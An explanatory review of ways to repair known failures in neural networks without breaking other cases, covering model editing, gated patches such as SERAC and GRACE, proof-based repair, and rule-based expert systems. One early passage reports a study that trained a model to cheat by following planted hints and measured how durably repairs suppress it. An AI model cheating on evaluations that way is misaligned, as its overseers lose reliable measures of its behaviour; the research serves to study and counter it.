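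The small changes add up. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues made long series of edits with ROME and MEMIT in 2024, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then collapsed abruptly. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, a 2025 study by Wanli Yang and colleagues, found that even single edits worked only 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier papers. The main reason was that earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token as it went along and stopped it at the right length, whereas in realistic use the model has to write the whole answer itself. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods in the study failed badly.

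### Making a fix survive the next one

A repaired failure becomes one of the old cases that later training can damage. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues tested how long such repairs last. They trained the model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then removed the habit with three methods and trained the repaired models further.

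Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model writes from the beginning. PEARL also gives it the first part of a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. The table shows how often the hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one:

| Repair method | Right after the repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new cheating examples |
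|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The rate was 70.3% before the repair. The middle column matters most for ordinary development, because the cheating nearly doubled with the two standard methods even though nobody was trying to bring it back. But the counts are small. The model answered somewhat over 100 test questions correctly without the hint, so 2.0% is about two questions and 5.9% about seven, averaged over three runs.

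With the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new cheating examples, probably because the fine-tuning data targeted the hint directly. PEARL did best on a broader failure, in which training on insecure code had made GPT-OSS-20B give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Further training on 18,000 insecure-code examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.8% to 14.8% in the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning, but the rate stayed below 2% in the model repaired with PEARL. Both of PEARL's results depend on recorded examples of the bad behaviour, which it uses as starting points.

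### Repair with no observed regression

Some customers expect a repaired network to behave like repaired software, with no working case broken. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe an attempt to meet this demand at Fujitsu. Their network sorted images of cars into seven classes. A tool called NeuRecoverLite looked for weights that mattered to the failures but not to the correct cases, and then searched for better values for those weights. It scored each candidate as follows:

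score = share of failures repaired + α × share of sampled correct cases kept + terms based on the loss

In a strict mode, the score was zero if even one of the sampled correct cases broke.

The engineers ran each of 66 settings ten times but do not state how many of the 660 runs succeeded. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking some correct cases. For a group of images defined by front and back views, they found settings that broke no correct cases, both with and without a simulated change in the data, but the gains in accuracy were small. When they required no regression on either the training or the test data, the tool repaired very few failures, sometimes one or none.

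"Regression-free" also means only that the repaired network still correctly classifies the evaluation images in the group under repair that the old network got right. A repair for front and back views could make the network misclassify a partly hidden car and still count as regression-free. The engineers also chose settings by hand and highlighted the results with the fewest regressions on the test data, so luck may have helped.

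Doubling the sample of protected cases from 500 to 1,000 led to more regressions, apparently because each broken case then lowered the score by only half as much.

All the methods for constraining retraining depend in this way on what the developers sampled or measured. Replay protects the kinds of examples in the replayed data, EWC estimates each weight's importance from a sample, and distillation trains the new model to match the old one only on the inputs used in training. Weight averaging doesn't require a set of examples to protect, but the team chooses α using a test set. Suppose a team tests 500 randomly chosen old cases that played no part in the repair, and none of them breaks. The true share of broken cases could still be as high as 0.6%, because at that rate a sample of 500 would contain no broken case about 5% of the time. Over a million such inputs, that would be 6,000 new failures,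 which could all be of one kind, such as pedestrians with umbrellas.

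## What happens when a known failure region is handled separately?

Instead of retraining, a team can leave the model alone and put two new parts beside it. A scope gate decides whether an input falls in the known failure region, and a handler answers the inputs that the gate accepts:

answer(x) = h(x) if the gate accepts x, otherwise f(x)

Here f is the unchanged model and h is the handler, which can be another network, a stored answer, a fixed rule or a person. If the gate doesn't send a photograph of a pedestrian with an umbrella to h, f processes it exactly as before, so a fix for cyclists at night can't change the output. This follows from the design, so the team doesn't need to test for it.

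The guarantee holds only if the weights stay the same and the gate rejects the input. OpenAI's prompt line about goblins meets only the first condition, since it goes into every Codex conversation. The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. In a chat, the handler's answer becomes part of the next input, so it can still affect what the old model writes later.

Handling a known failure region separately removes the interference, but it requires a gate that decides which inputs belong to the region, and building one can be as hard as the original problem. A gate for cyclists at night has to recognise them in the same photographs where the network misses them, so it needs either better information than the network has or a broader criterion, such as darkness. If the gate misses an input from the region, the old failure remains, and if it wrongly accepts an ordinary input, that input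 goes to a handler that wasn't designed for it.

### What a false acceptance costs

Suppose a system receives a million inputs and 1,000 of them lie in the failure region. The gate catches 950 of these but also wrongly accepts 0.5% of the other 999,000. On inputs inside the region, the handler is right 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the model. On inputs outside it, the handler is right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the model.

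| Accepted inputs | Number | Model would get right | Handler gets right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the region | 950 | 190 | 855 | +665 |
| Outside the region | 4,995 | 4,745 | 2,997 | −1,748 |

The system gains 665 correct answers and loses about 1,750, so it would do better without the fix. Ordinary inputs are so common that even when only 0.5% of them are accepted, just 16% of the accepted inputs belong to the region. A team that tested only the region would see accuracy there rise from 20% to 86.5% and would probably release the fix.

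The fix breaks even when gains equal losses:

break-even false-acceptance rate = (950 × 0.70) ÷ (999,000 × 0.35) ≈ 0.19%

To be 95% confident that a gate's false-acceptance rate is below this level, the team would have to test about 1,600 ordinary inputs and see no false acceptances.

A stricter gate can be better even if it misses more of the region. If it caught only 700 of the 1,000 inputs but wrongly accepted 0.05% of inputs outside the region, the system would gain 490 correct answers and lose about 175. The team can also train the handler on ordinary inputs. If the handler were right 90% of the time both inside and outside the region, the gate could wrongly accept up to 1.3% of outside inputs before the fix did net harm.

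A gate has to be much more accurate when the failure is rare. If the region held 100 inputs instead of 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the break-even rate would be about 0.019%.

The errors also add up as a team adds gates. Suppose it has 100 gates that make their mistakes independently, and each wrongly accepts only 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The share that at least one of them catches is

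1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The gates would catch fewer inputs if they made the same mistakes, and 10% if they never overlapped. Whether they help overall depends on how common the failures are. If each of the 100 regions holds 100 inputs in a million, the gates gain about 6,650 correct answers per million inputs and lose about 33,000.

### Stored corrections with a learned gate

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to language models in a system called SERAC. SERAC stores corrections as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For each new question, a small network estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small network takes the question and that correction as input and generates the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers.

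On a hard question-answering test, SERAC with ten corrections in memory got 91.3% of the in-scope questions right and changed 2.8% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on the same corrections got 32.1% right and changed 10.9%. On an easier test, SERAC took 75 corrections with almost no loss, while two methods that edit weights did more damage than repair after the same number. The order of the corrections makes no difference to SERAC, because each new one is simply added to a list.

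Because the gate and the handler are separate networks, Mitchell and colleagues could score them separately on the hard test:

| Type of question | Gate right | Handler right |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| In scope, needs reasoning | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Out of scope, unrelated | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Out of scope, closely related | 96.7% | 4.2% |

The handler is nearly perfect within its scope and nearly useless outside it, so overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the gate. The gate wrongly accepts 0.4% of unrelated questions, twice the break-even rate in the worked example, and this handler does much worse outside its scope than the 60% assumed there. These errors lower the benchmark score only slightly, because questions about the corrected facts are far more common in the benchmark than they would be in real use.

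Near misses are harder still. In a fact-checking test, the gate correctly rejected only 70.6% of closely related claims. Many of these claims depend on quantities, such as whether the United States had 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. One version of SERAC's gate summarises the correction and the new text separately and compares the summaries, which can lose such a detail. In one comparison, a gate that processed both texts together cut the share of wrongly changed answers from 24.7% to 7.4%, but it needed more computation.

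### Matching by distance

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, introduced, needs no separate training for its gate. It works inside one layer of the model:

1. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE stores the list of numbers that enters the chosen layer for that input. This is the key.
2. It learns a replacement for the layer's output that makes the model give the right answer. This is the value.
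3. It gives the key a radius. If a later input produces numbers within that distance of the key, the layer outputs the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as before.

A larger radius covers more rewordings of the same question, but also more unrelated questions. When a new correction is close to an old one with the same answer, GRACE widens the old correction's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

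Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, which took only 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, on a scale where 1 means that the words of every answer match. Its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69, compared with 0.56 after fine-tuning. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the whole loss of 0.03 came from ordinary questions that fell inside a key's radius.

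A second test shows how large that loss can get. A model that sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic was 99% accurate on older documents before the corrections. After 381 corrections on newer ones, its accuracy on the older ones fell to 81%. That is a large drop for a method that leaves every weight unchanged, although GRACE still had the best average of the methods compared. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because the rules for sorting the documents had changed and similar documents now needed different answers.

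### Memory-based editors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has pushed the number of corrections up, from 75 in the SERAC test to 15,000 in *MEMOIR* (2025) and 50,000 in a study by Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*. Fang and colleagues compared several methods on the same questions. These are the scores for a Llama model with 8 billion weights after 1,000 corrections:

| Method | Corrected questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers kept |
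|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| AlphaEdit (edits weights) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

GRACE protects everything else perfectly here because its gate activates for the exact question and almost none of its paraphrases, so GRACE works much like a lookup table. *PRISM Edit* (2026) also found that GRACE and WISE did reasonably well on direct questions and worse on paraphrases.

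HoReN keeps GRACE's stored entries and changes how the gate compares them. Fang and colleagues found that the direction of the numbers in a layer reflects the fact, while their size varies with the wording. Comparing only directions raised the score on reworded questions from 0.07 to 0.33, and nudging each new question slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles raised it to 0.93. The nudge has to be small because, as they proved, running the basic procedure indefinitely would move every question, even unrelated ones, in among the stored corrections.

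After 50,000 corrections, all three of HoReN's scores were still above 0.89, but the unrelated questions in that test are easy to tell apart from the corrected ones. On another benchmark, where the questions whose answers should stay the same share subjects and relations with the corrections, HoReN's score for preserving those answers fell to between 0.63 and 0.68. AlphaEdit did much worse, at 0.17 to 0.27, but HoReN's gate still let the corrections disturb about a third of the neighbouring answers.

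One way to handle near misses is to split the gate's job into two steps. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes an editor for models that read both images and text. The editor retrieves the most similar stored correction, and a separate check then decides whether that correction applies.

*LadderEdit* (2026) describes two ways to store fixes. Separate entries take up space in proportion to the number of corrections, while in a shared memory of fixed size, later corrections compete with earlier ones. WISE uses a shared side memory of this kind. On a Qwen model, its score on the corrected questions fell from 0.90 after 100 corrections to 0.21 after 10,000, so there was interference again, this time between the fixes. HoReN's separate entries take up about 4 million numbers per 1,000 corrections. For 50,000 corrections, that is about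 2.5% of the size of an 8-billion-weight model, which seems acceptable.

Storing fixes separately can still break other cases. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), GRACE was the only editor that kept meaningful pass rates on every model after successive edits, but a variant called A-GRACE scored zero on programming tasks outside the edits for two of the three models. This would happen if its gate applied stored fixes to almost every input. Weight editing can also withstand many edits. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), AlphaEdit fell to zero on every measure after 10,000 single edits to a Llama model, but a version with better protection for existing knowledge still got 77.8% of its edits right.

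Most of these scores may overstate how well the methods work. The realistic tests in *The Mirage of Model Editing* cut GRACE's success rate on single corrections from 98.3% to 1.2%, and they lowered the scores of weight editors too. The main problem was the handler, since the model gave the right answer and then added wrong information. In another test, the researchers kept the easy scoring and only added a task instruction before the question. GRACE's score fell from 0.998 to 0.412, probably because the extra words moved the question outside the stored radius.

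A simpler kind of memory may work better for facts. In retrieval augmentation, a search tool finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, and the ordinary model uses that text to answer. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of about 506,000 questions from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They concluded that retrieval, or continued fine-tuning combined with weight averaging, can do better than specialised editors at this scale. When Mitchell and colleagues tried retrieval in 2022, their model got only 48.7% of the corrected questions right on the easier test, compared with 98.6% for SERAC. That model was small and often failed to use the text in its prompt, which is less of a problem in current models.

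### A correction with a proof

REASSURE, one of the 16 methods that You and colleagues compared, uses geometry instead of a learned gate. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes the method, which is designed for networks whose units use the ReLU function. This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Across all inputs that turn on the same units, the network's output is a linear function. Such a set of inputs is called a linear region, and it has flat sides.

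To repair a failing input, REASSURE finds its linear region and solves for the smallest linear correction p(x) that brings every output in the region within the permitted range. It also builds a small support network g(x), which equals 1 in the region and drops to 0 just outside it. The repaired network is

f(x) + max(p(x) + K × g(x) − K, 0) − max(−p(x) + K × g(x) − K, 0)

where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction. Inside the region, g(x) is 1, the Ks cancel and the two terms add up to p(x). Where g(x) is 0, both terms are zero and the old output stands.

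Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, 0) + max(2x₁ − x₂, 0)

The output should never exceed 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. Both units are on at this point, and the smallest correction for its region is −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output there by 0.9, to 1.7. At (0.2, 0.9) the second unit is off, so the point lies in another region and its output stays at 1.0.

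Fu and Li proved that if g(x) drops steeply enough, the repair leaves every region that doesn't touch the repaired one unchanged. In a neighbouring region, the output can change within a thin strip along the border. If that region satisfied the rule before the repair, it still does, because the outputs in the strip lie between permitted values and the permitted set is convex.

The proof needs a written rule for the permitted outputs, and some control systems have one. Fu and Li tested a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. One rule requires the advice "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The network violated this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired all of them without breaking any of 79 correct regions under the mirror-image rule, while overall accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. A rival method with weaker guarantees also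 repaired all 87, but its accuracy fell to 85.6%. REASSURE's repair made the network much bigger, since each region needed about 66 new parameters. The 87 regions therefore add some 5,700 parameters to a network that started with about 3,000.

For images, linear regions are far too small to serve as failure regions. Fu and Li repaired 100 misread digits from a standard test set of 10,000, and accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Within rounding, the 100 repaired digits account for the entire gain, and the same holds for their repairs of 10, 20 and 50 digits. Fine-tuning on the 100 digits lowered accuracy to 81.9%, so confining the repair did avoid damage to other digits. But a repair that covers only known inputs will not help a user whose input is new.

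For a larger image classifier, Fu and Li applied the correction to the features in a late layer. This makes the computation manageable and may cover more similar images, but the guarantee no longer applies to the original inputs. Repairing 50 errors lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%. The method also requires a network built from linear pieces, as many image classifiers are. Most current language models use smooth functions, so they have no linear regions to repair.

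### Patches in plain English

A person can also describe the failure region in words. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write corrections such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" and not to a report that the police found a bomb in the restaurant. One part of the network estimates the probability g that the condition holds, another part works out the answer given the patch, and the system mixes the two:

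answer = g × patched answer + (1 − g) × original answer

Patches specified whether food or service should decide the label of restaurant reviews that praised one and criticised the other. The model's labels matched the patches 79.6% of the time, up from 52.1%, and 99.4% of its answers stayed the same where the patches didn't apply. On a task of recognising married couples, seven patches raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed couples and false ones, from 65.5 to 72.9. Fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples to match that.

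The gate also performed poorly on the couples task. Used alone, six of the seven patches left the score below the original 65.5, and one lowered it to 49.4. The patches worked when combined because the system picks the one with the highest gate probability, g, and the ranking was often right even when the probabilities were too high. But when a patch changed an answer, the chosen patch actually applied in only 42.9% of cases.

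This design also provides only part of the guarantee. The gate shares most of its network with the model, so the team has to train the model further before using any patches. That step alone lowered the score on the couples task from 65.5 to 61.4. And because g is a probability, a patch that doesn't apply can still change the answer slightly.

### Declining, handing over and staying away

The handler can return no answer or pass the input to a person, which changes the effect of a false acceptance. Suppose the gate in the worked example sends its 5,945 accepted inputs to people who are right 95% of the time. The system gains about 710 correct answers inside the region and, on average, loses none outside it. But at a minute per case, these people spend 99 hours on the work, 84% of it on inputs the model could have handled.

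Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low and refer the input elsewhere. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that if a mistake has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the best rule is to refer an input whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds c. The rule needs accurate probabilities, but a model can be confidently wrong throughout a failure region. A gate for a known failure region refers every input it places in that region, however confident the model is.

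People make mistakes too. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus. How well a hand-over works depends on how clearly the person can see the situation and how much time they have. Half a second is too short for a driver who has been reading email to take over, while a radiologist can look at a scan again the next day.

Operating limits apply the same idea to whole journeys. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These may include certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Outside them, the car hands control to a driver, stops safely or doesn't set out.

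The best limits are triggered by something other than the faulty network. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school transport hours. A clock can enforce that almost perfectly, without the car having to recognise a bus, but nearly all the trips it cancels would have gone well. A narrower limit, such as avoiding stopped school buses, would disrupt fewer trips, but it relies on the car recognising them, which may be what failed.

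### What remains unsolved

A gate can only cover failures that somebody has found. If the network also misses cyclists in fog and nobody has noticed, no gate will open for them. Retraining might fix related cases that the team didn't know about.

Handling a failure separately also leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged, so related answers can stay wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a model that names swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. GRACE can correct that answer to COVID, but the model's answer for the second-to-last pandemic, which should now be swine flu, will stay the same. SERAC can make some of these inferences because its handler takes the correction as text input, but only if the gate sends the question to the handler.

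Patches can also conflict. Suppose one patch handles cyclists at night and another handles heavy rain, and a cyclist appears on a rainy night. SERAC and the plain-English patches use whichever correction matches best and ignore the other, even when the answer needs both. HoReN stores contradictory corrections and uses the closer one. REASSURE can join overlapping repairs without conflict because they all enforce the same written rule. If two teams have written incompatible rules, someone has to decide which takes priority, because a similarity score can't determine that. Hand-written rule systems require the same decision.

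A team may still have good reasons to prefer a narrow fix to one that generalises. It can run the gate over a million logged inputs and list the 5,945 whose answers could change, which people could check in a few days. After retraining, any of the million answers could have changed. The team can also delete a faulty correction and restore the old behaviour exactly. For a collision-avoidance system, or a diagnostic model whose weaknesses doctors have learned to watch for, a short list of possible changes may be worth more than a higher average score. The argument is weaker for a chatbot with thousands of rare failures, each of which would need its own gate.

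The old behaviour lasts only until somebody replaces the model. GRACE's keys are numbers computed with one set of weights, so they are of little use with a retrained network. SERAC stores text, and Mitchell and colleagues moved its gate and handler between T5 language models of different sizes with almost no change in results. Even if the patch transfers, the new model may outperform the handler in the old failure region. If the model gets 95% of those inputs right and the handler gets 90%, the patch adds errors, and the team will find out only if it tests the new model with the gate switched off.

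## Do explicit rules avoid the same problem?

Programmers complained about fixes that break other things long before neural networks were in wide use. Hand-written programs have no shared weights, so interference between weight updates can't explain every case in which a fix causes new failures. Some developers of rule-based programs limited these failures by attaching each correction to the rule that had given the wrong answer.

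### Bug fixes that add bugs

The best-known estimate of how often fixing a defect introduces another is 20 to 50 percent, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975). Brooks, a former manager of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave no source for the estimate, although his notes give sources for neighbouring claims. In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter he added in 1995, he described the book's assertions as facts and rules of thumb from experience. The estimate looks like one of the rules of thumb.

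Brooks gave two reasons why fixing one defect often introduces another. First, a defect that shows up as a local failure often has effects across the whole system, so a quick fix repairs only the visible part. Second, the person making the fix is usually not the one who wrote the code, and is often a junior programmer or trainee. He concluded that a team should in theory rerun every earlier test after each fix, and that real testing has to come close to this even though it is very costly. He also reported an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT that bugs solved in earlier releases tend to reappear in a new one.

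Even at Brooks's rates, the repairs eventually come to an end. If each fix has a probability p of adding one new bug, clearing 100 bugs takes on average

100 ÷ (1 − p) fixes

If each fix has a 20% chance of introducing a new bug, clearing 100 bugs takes 125 fixes on average. At 50%, it takes 200. If every fix introduces another bug, the work never ends, and Brooks expected old systems to drift toward that point. He cited a study by Lehman and Belady of successive releases of a large operating system. The number of modules grew steadily, but the number that each release affected grew exponentially. That growth has to stop eventually, since a release can't affect more modules than there are. In Brooks's account, repairs gradually destroy a program's structure until fixing bugs no longer reduces their number and the team has to redesign the program from scratch.

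*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes. These figures include fixes that left part of the original bug in place, so the share that added a new bug is lower. Brooks's range therefore looks somewhat high for operating systems.

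Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files before. This fits Brooks's second reason, but it is weak support without the same figure for correct fixes.

We can't compare these rates directly with a negative flip rate, because they are measured per fix rather than per input. All eight repairs in the earlier table from the study by You and colleagues broke some correct answers, so counting per fix would make neural repair look far worse than ordinary programming. But a single software bug can also cause wrong results for every input that reaches it.

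### The rules that configured Digital's computers

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as separate if-then rules, which might seem safer to change than an ordinary program. One of the most successful, R1 (later called XCON), took a customer's order for a VAX computer and worked out a complete configuration. John McDermott wrote it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which had failed to do the job with a conventional program. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, and Digital estimated it saved $25 million a year.

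XCON kept the facts about an order in a shared working memory. An interpreter looked for rules whose conditions matched those facts, applied one of those rules, and searched again. Each rule could change the working memory and so determine which rules matched next.

Suppose one rule puts the disk controller in the first free slot, and a later rule depends on the controller's cable reaching that slot. The team then adds a rule that gives the first slot to a network card. This is correct for network cards, but it pushes the disk controller into a slot that the cable can't reach. The two old rules haven't changed, but together they now produce a wrong result. The rules interact through their shared working memory, much as fixes to a network interact through shared weights.

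Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Many of these changes must have followed changes in Digital's products, so the figure doesn't measure errors. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In the old program, the order of the steps often depended on details of the rules' conditions. RIME made developers divide the work into subtasks and state what each rule was for, such as proposing an action, ruling one out or carrying out the chosen one. Maintainers could then see more easily which other rules a change might affect. The rules still shared information, so RIME could reduce interactions between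 them but not eliminate them. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show how many mistakes the redesign prevented. It is good evidence that a working system had become hard to maintain.

### Attaching a correction to the rule that failed

A much smaller expert system, GARVAN-ES1, had similar problems. It had interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney since 1984, using about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. Compton and Jansen traced its maintenance problems to the way experts explain themselves. In their view, an expert justifies a decision for the case in front of him and never reports how he reached it. The justification is accurate in that context but can be wrong in others. A doctor who says "because this hormone is high" may be assuming several other facts about the patient.

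Compton and Jansen therefore developed ripple-down rules, which they described in papers from 1988 and 1990. Each rule keeps the case that prompted it, called its cornerstone case. A correction works like this:

1. The system finds the first rule that fits the new case, then checks that rule's exceptions, then any exceptions to those. The last rule that fits gives the answer.
2. An expert rejects the answer and supplies the right one.
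3. The system compares the new case with the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong answer, and lists the differences.
4. The expert picks one or more differences as the conditions of a new rule.
5. The system attaches the new rule as an exception to the one that failed, and stores the new case with it.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example with real patients. T3 is a thyroid hormone, the free thyroxine index estimates how much of another one is available, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The system used code numbers for diagnoses:

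| | Patient 2 | Patient 25 | Patient 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low | low |
| Free thyroxine index | low | low | low |
| TSH | normal | high | high |
| Recorded as sick | yes | no | yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

The rules for these patients are:

- If T3 and the free thyroxine index are both low, the diagnosis is 32 (from patient 2).
  - Except if TSH is high, when it is 11 (from patient 25).
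    - Except if the patient is also sick, when it is 15 (from patient 41).

Before the last exception existed, patient 41 received diagnosis 11. The system compared her with patient 25, and the differences included being sick, being recorded as ovulatory and having a borderline TSH result. The expert chose "sick". Patient 25 is not sick, so she keeps diagnosis 11. Patient 2 is sick, but her TSH is normal, so the system never checks the new exception for her. A free-standing rule that gave every sick patient diagnosis 15 would conflict with patient 2's correct diagnosis.

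Gaines and Compton point out that a new rule can change the answer only for cases that one existing rule used to decide. The structure guarantees this, as it does with a scope gate.

A correction can still break other cases in that group. Suppose three earlier patients were also sick and had the same hormone results as patient 41, and diagnosis 11 was right for them. The system stored only patient 25, so the new exception would change the diagnosis for any similar future patient without warning. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the check is "not total validation" and protects only the stored cases. Those cases are a regression set that grows by one with each correction.

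The expert also decides how broadly the repair applies. Requiring all three differences would have made the exception narrower, so it would have been less likely to cause new errors but would have corrected fewer mistakes for future patients.

### From one hospital to millions of reports

When developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, they replaced 650 complicated rules with about 550 simpler ones. According to Gaines and Compton, the developers went from adding about two rules a day to adding ten an hour. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, since the developers could draw on a finished system that already covered the same diagnoses.

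PEIRS is a better test because most of its rules were added while it was in use. It added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and about 100 of them received comments. Developers wrote some 200 rules before PEIRS went into routine use, and a trainee pathologist added the rest without a programmer, bringing the total to about 2,000. Pathologists checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system couldn't exchange data with it.

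Members of the PEIRS group helped to found Pacific Knowledge Systems, which then sold the method to other laboratories. One of its knowledge bases reached 3,000 rules in eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule. Richards (2009) reports in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that the time per rule did not increase as the system grew, even with thousands of rules.

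These hours don't include the time people spend checking reports or the work of connecting the software to a laboratory's computers, which *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* calls a major issue. The appendix also discloses that Compton owns a small share of the company.

Slides from the University of New South Wales, UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, give totals for a large private laboratory:

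| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Reports interpreted | 6,302,456 |
| Rules added | 16,558 |
| Time spent adding rules | 353 hours |
| Error rate | 0.2% (1.3%) |

The slides rightly put a question mark after "error". An error rate of 0.2% is about 12,600 reports, which is not far from the number of rules, so the figure may count the reports that pathologists corrected by adding a rule. If so, it measures how often they intervened and leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

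Beamtree (2023), which sells the RippleDown software, cites a study of over 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011, in which the software released 85.4% without a manual check. It held back reports with patterns it didn't recognise and those flagged by a rule that a pathologist had written. A high release rate saves a lot of work, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and it gives experts fewer chances to spot a wrong comment.

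Compton and colleagues tried having the system flag cases that might need a person's help. It recorded the range of values in earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules, and gave a warning when a new case had a value outside that range. In a first test, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The warnings caught every error, though they were unnecessary in about 40% of cases. In a larger test on several datasets, the warnings caught many errors but not all, since a case can have an unusual combination of values even when each value is ordinary.

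### What the exceptions cost

Experts who attach knowledge to one place may have to enter it again elsewhere. If severe illness changes the right diagnosis under ten rules, the expert may have to add ten exceptions, each after another patient is misdiagnosed. The problem is worse when a case needs several answers. In Richards's example, five rules identify animals. If the developer later wants each answer to include the type of animal, such as "mammal", every rule needs an exception and the total doubles to ten.

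A later version, multiple-classification ripple-down rules, which Pacific Knowledge Systems uses, can give several independent answers to one case. It needs eight rules for the same animals. But it gives up part of the containment, because an expert can add a rule at the top level, where any case may trigger it. Kang, Preston and Compton explain in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the expert must add conditions until the new rule excludes every stored case that doesn't need its conclusion. This usually takes only two or three comparisons. A top-level rule has no structural limit, like the one in the thyroid example, on which unstored cases it can affect.

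The result also depends on the order in which cases arrive, because each rule becomes the context for later corrections. Kang and colleagues built systems from three datasets in nine random orders, using a program in place of the expert. Error rates varied between orders, though apparently less in the multiple-classification version, but they did not test these differences statistically. Systems did worse when the program chose the conditions for new rules at random, so the method relies on an expert who can tell which differences matter.

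This approach also needs features that let the expert state how two cases differ. If two patients have identical records but need different diagnoses, no exception can separate them. The expert then has to order another test, add a new feature or accept both diagnoses as possible. A pathology report is a short list of named measurements, so the expert can often state the difference. A driver-assistance network receives millions of pixels, and nobody can write "except if this is a cyclist" unless something already detects cyclists.

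### Three ways to repair a known failure

The three kinds of repair compare as follows:

| | Retraining | Gated neural patch | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to similar failures | Can reach cases that nobody identified | As far as the gate and handler generalise | Reaches cases that meet the stated conditions under the same rule |
| Containment of damage | Any answer may change | Only inputs that the gate accepts | Only cases that one rule used to decide, or any case for a new top-level rule |
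| Inspecting the change | Compare outputs before and after | List the accepted inputs; the gate's reasons may be unreadable | Read the conditions and the case behind them |
| Growth in upkeep | Retest old behaviour after every run | More gates to maintain, and their false acceptances add up | A minute or two per rule in pathology, with some repeated work |

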